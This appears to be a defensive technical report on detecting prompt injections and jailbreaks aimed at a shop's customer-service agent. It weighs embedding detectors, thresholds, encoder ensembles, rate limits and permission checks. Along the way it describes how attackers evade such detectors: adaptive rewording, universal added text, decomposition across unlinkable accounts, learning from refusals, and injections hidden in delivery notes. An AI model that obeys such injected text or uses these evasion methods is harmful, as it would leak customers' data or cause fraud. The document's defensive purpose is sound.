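| Opponent | What the opponent can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | Sends the same attack to any agent | Nearly all the tests described so far |
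| Knows that the detector exists | Words an attack to resemble ordinary prompts | Some tests, mostly of trained classifiers |
| Observes the detector's decisions | Tries again after a refusal and learns from what passes | Very few tests |

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a classifier over embeddings on three kinds of jailbreak. It caught all 60 jailbreaks of the first kind and all 100 of the second once they were decoded. The third kind required a lower threshold, at which the classifier caught every attack and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. These results don't show how well the classifier would detect attackers who adapt to it, because the researchers chose all three kinds in advance.

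Adaptive attacks succeed considerably more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences and recorded the highest success rate any attack achieved against each. On one small language model, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Three defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks. The seven defences in the first paper don't flag prompts for being far from a baseline, so adaptive attacks could weaken the shop's detector more or less than they weakened those defences.

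### Why a threshold leaves room for attacks

If the shop flags prompts that score above 0.3, its nearest-neighbour detector accepts every text whose embedding has a cosine of at least 0.7 with some past prompt. The accepted region has to be much larger than the set of past prompts, because customers keep asking about parcels in new ways. The encoder maps an enormous number of texts into this region, and the shop has seen very few of them.

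A false positive rate of 0.1% means that 99.9% of harmless prompts fall inside the region, but it doesn't limit how many harmful prompts do too. An attacker needs only one harmful prompt that falls inside, and a region wide enough for an agent's normal variety of prompts will probably contain some. If customers could only choose among ten fixed sentences, the region might be small enough to exclude all harmful requests, but then the shop could check for those sentences without using embeddings.

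Narrowing the region treated as normal causes more false alarms. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.2, and 2% of harmless prompts score at least as high. To catch it, the shop would have to accept about 400 false alarms a day instead of 20. If the attacker found a wording that scored 0.1, and 10% of harmless prompts scored at least that, the number would rise to 2,000.

For some requests, no threshold works. When Anna asks the agent, "What is the delivery address for order 4821?", it should answer because the order is hers, but it should refuse when Ben sends the same words. The only difference is permission, which the text doesn't contain, so any threshold that lets Anna's prompt through also lets Ben's through. On a test of such pairs, every detector that uses only the text has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

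If Ben changes one digit of his own order number, his prompt does differ from the one he is entitled to send. But the encoders that Deng and colleagues tested did no better than chance, on average, when the right answer depended on a four-digit number. Even if an encoder represented every digit perfectly, the number wouldn't show who owned the order.

Attackers have more trouble looking normal when the attack itself requires unusual text. An instruction hidden in a delivery note has to resemble other delivery notes and also make the agent act on it, and these aims may conflict. A dishonest refund request involves no such conflict because it can be worded like an honest one. *PIShield* (2025) reports evidence of the conflict for hidden instructions, using a detector that reads a language model's internal state. Even when simulated attackers had full access to the detector and the model, the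 detector missed few injections on four benchmarks. However, the researchers designed these attacks themselves, and another attacker might find a better one.

### What mean subtraction restored

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found that for some encoders, adding the same piece of text to many different inputs can shift their similarity, and that this can also work on other encoders. They traced the weakness to the fact that many encoders produce embeddings whose mean is far from zero.

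Their main fix is to subtract this mean. They tested it on one encoder, sentence-t5-base, with three kinds of classifier that judged prompts and replies. Subtracting the mean restored most or all of the AUROC lost to the added text, and also raised AUROC on unaltered text. Standardisation offered little protection. The researchers also recommend removing rare and garbled tokens from the encoder's vocabulary, but usually only the encoder's developer can do that.

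The test used additions that the researchers had found by attacking uncorrected embeddings. It doesn't show whether somebody who knew about the correction could find others, or how much the correction would help a detector that measures distance from past prompts. A reason to use it anyway is that it seems to have little downside. When Ren and colleagues compared five encoders, subtracting the mean raised the average score on ordinary tasks by between 0.03 and 0.59 percentage points, though they didn't test it against attackers in that comparison. The shop should estimate the mean from general text, not from its own baseline.

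### Several encoders

*On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (Mashaido and Das, 2026) found that the embeddings of disguised prompts can partly overlap with those of clean prompts even when a detector's test scores are high, and that larger models don't eliminate the overlap. Instead of relying on a larger model, the shop could score each prompt with several encoders, which may have different weaknesses.

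The gain from combining encoders depends on how much their weaknesses differ. Suppose each of three encoders misses 30% of adapted attacks and the shop flags a prompt if any of them does. Only 2.7% of attacks pass all three if their misses are independent, but 30% pass if all three miss the same attacks. Flagging this way can also triple false alarms, from 20 a day to 60. To keep the total at 20, the shop could give each encoder a false positive rate of 0.033%, but a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 2,999 calibration prompts.

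Research on spam supports flagging a message even if only a few detectors classify it as spam. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) combined up to seven detectors and found that this rule worked best against altered messages. Requiring most or all detectors to agree made the combination less robust, because an attacker could then exploit a weakness that several of them shared. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) also notes that some attacks transfer between models and fool several at once. Since the effect that Liang and colleagues found can carry over between encoders, the shop shouldn't assume that its encoders will fail independently.

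Using different versions of a text can help, as can using different encoders. *BrowseSafe++* showed a language model three text versions of each web page. Of the attacks the model detected, it detected 18.5% in only one version. But the attacks were fixed, so using three versions might help less against an attacker who knew about all of them.

A small adaptive test gives some support for combining different detection methods. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) adapted 20 attacks to evade a detector that looks for changes in writing style, and the detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. A combination of that detector and several others still caught all 20, or 14 without its trained classifier. But the attacks were adapted only to the style detector, and an attacker who targeted the whole combination might do better.

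### A private baseline and limits on repeated attempts

An attacker can often obtain the shop's encoder, but not its past prompts or its threshold. Munirathinam argues that defences that rely on such private information are stronger than those that rely only on published code. This is plausible, but the shop's ordinary prompts are easy to guess, because anyone who has shopped online knows roughly how customers ask about a parcel.

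An attacker may also learn private settings from the detector's decisions. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) examined a detector of unusual network traffic that used a secret to decide how to process each packet. An attacker could recover the secret after interacting briefly with the detector, which made evasion easier than if there had been no secret. The paper also describes a simple countermeasure. Its detector didn't use embeddings, so the result suggests a risk for embedding-based detectors with private baselines but doesn't measure how much keeping the baseline private helps.

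Secrecy therefore works best together with a limit on attempts. If each attempt at an adapted attack independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 60. If the shop suspends an account after three flagged prompts, the chance falls to 14% per account. An attacker with ten accounts would still have a 79% chance, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the shop can link accounts to the same attacker or make new ones hard to create.

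The shop can also count prompts that nearly trigger an alarm. For each source, Munirathinam's software keeps a moving average like the one for updating a baseline. A prompt counts as 1 if it scores just below the threshold and as 0 otherwise. If each new prompt has a weight of 0.1, ten near misses in a row raise the average from 0 to 0.65. When the average gets too high, the software lowers the threshold for that source until a period passes without near misses. In a test with a threshold of 0.7, ten prompts from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The software then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63, but allowed a prompt with the same score from another source. The test shows that the software works as designed, but doesn't measure how well it stops attackers. The software could also penalise an honest customer whose questions are all slightly unusual.

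#### When the shop cannot connect accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting harmful tasks split across several harmless-looking requests. The system compares each request with earlier ones from all users, so it doesn't need to know who sent them. One encoder, trained on labelled examples, places parts of the same harmful task close together. A second, fixed encoder helps to avoid flagging people who merely ask about the same subject. The system found more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%, or fewer than 40 false alarms a day at the shop's volume. Simulated adaptive attacks succeeded 18% of the time.

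A later study with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is much less encouraging. It considers attackers who can use accounts that a service can't link to each other and can learn from its refusals. It proves that for any fixed low rate of refusing harmless requests, the chance of a successful attack approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. This holds even for an ideal defender who sees every request and knows exactly what each answer would provide.

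They also tested ten policies on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. The policies were allowed to refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. A simulated attacker who learned from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan.

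These results concern services that answer questions, but the shop's detector lacks the same information. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a defence needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts or limits on what each user may do. The shop has an advantage over an anonymous chatbot because it can link many accounts through orders, addresses and payment cards. It can also give a neutral reply to a flagged prompt instead of explaining why it refused, although an attacker will usually notice whether the refund arrived.

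### Wording and perplexity checks

Checking a prompt's exact wording can catch details that its embedding captures poorly. *MIPIAD* (2026) added short sequences of characters to a neural injection detector and raised its F1 from 0.894 to 0.921. The paper suggests that attacks made from templates have recognisable wording, which may explain part of the gain. Checking the wording would help less against attacks written from scratch.

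Munirathinam's version compares a prompt with known attacks while allowing for synonyms and extra words. On a collection of 60 attacks and 56 harmless prompts, it raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 without adding any false alarms. On 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks, it raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13. An attacker who knew the method reduced its detection rate on another set from 19 out of 20 to zero.

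These false alarms are hard to avoid because harmless prompts can contain the same words as attacks. Among 872 difficult harmless prompts in *PIDS-Bench*, 22.7% contained terms associated with overriding instructions. One simple classifier assigned an 85% probability of injection to a request for help with *resisting* attacks. The shop's customers rarely discuss AI security, so its agent would probably have fewer of these false alarms than an agent for software developers.

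Perplexity detects a different property, improbable text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

where P is the probability that a language model gives each token. If every token has a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. Some automatically generated attacks contain garbled strings, and about 90% of one such type had a perplexity above 1,000 in an earlier study cited by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

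Fluent attacks don't have this property. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources, and a perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials, even though the attackers weren't trying to avoid it. The trials reused the same prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would be, but zero detections in 100 independent prompts would still suggest a true detection rate below about 3%. A perplexity check may still be worthwhile for garbled text if the shop tests it on pasted tracking records, which are full of improbable codes and could trigger false alarms.

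### Permission checks outside the model

The shop can solve the problem of Anna and Ben without a better detector. Its order-lookup tool can take the customer's identity from the login session rather than from the prompt, and return only that customer's orders. Ben then can't get another customer's orders, however he words the request, and Anna gets her address even if her wording is unusual.

In guidance covered by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to limit each query to the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, and to filter the results before they reach the model. A person who can't open a record through the normal application shouldn't be able to get it through an agent. This is expert advice rather than an experimental result, but the case for it here depends on whether the shop has written the permission check correctly and whether every tool uses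 it, not on a detection rate.

The same guidance warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, a way to contact outsiders, and exposure to untrusted text. The shop's agent has all three, since it looks up orders, sends emails and reads couriers' notes. Allowing it to email only the address on the customer's account would remove much of its ability to send data elsewhere. An attacker could still try to change that address first, so any change to it needs its own check.

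Permissions don't stop harm that a user has the authority to cause. An injection in a delivery note might make the agent cancel Anna's order while it is acting for her. Permissions also don't stop a dishonest refund request, which the shop still has to check against the courier's records. And an employee who is allowed to open every customer's record could misuse that access without exceeding their permissions. In that last case, a detector of unusual requests adds protection that permissions don't provide.

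Decoy tools can provide another alarm that doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. Munirathinam's software gives the agent tools that have no legitimate use, so a call to one is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. It has passed software tests, but Munirathinam hasn't yet measured how many attacks it catches.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

A detector may still be worth running even if determined attackers can get past it, because many attackers put in little effort. Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers saw no particularly sophisticated attacks, although malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. It would also miss an attack written for one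 shop's agent and sent to it privately, so the sample probably overstates the share of unsophisticated attackers.

Defences can make attacks much harder without making them impossible. In tests described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), researchers found ways past the safeguards of every AI system they tried. But for requests involving biological misuse, experts took 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. Those safeguards include much more than an embedding detector, so adding a detector alone is unlikely to produce a similar increase.

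A separate check can also catch attacks that the agent would obey. *BrowseSafe++* tested fifteen language models on carrying out tasks and, separately, on detecting injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it recognised the injection as an attack when asked to look for one. This supports checking prompts separately, though it doesn't show that distance from past prompts is the best check.

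The shop can estimate whether the detector pays for itself. Suppose it faces an average of two attacks a day. Of these, 1.8 come from people who ignore the detector, and it catches 70% of them. The other 0.2 come from people who adapt to it, and it catches 10% of those. The detector therefore stops 1.28 attacks a day. Its 20 daily false alarms cost £2 each, or £40 in total, so it is worthwhile if stopping an attack saves more than about £31 on average. The shop should count only attacks that its permission checks would have let through, since it gains nothing from stopping the others twice.

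This average can be misleading if the attackers who adapt are also the ones who want the customer list, because the detector would then stop many small frauds but miss the attack that matters most. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) tested detectors of altered vectors in embedding stores, describes them as "a probabilistic deterrent against casual attackers" and recommends against relying on them for security. The shop can treat its own detector the same way. The detector is a reasonable addition to an agent that already has only the access it needs, but having one is a poor reason to give an agent more access.
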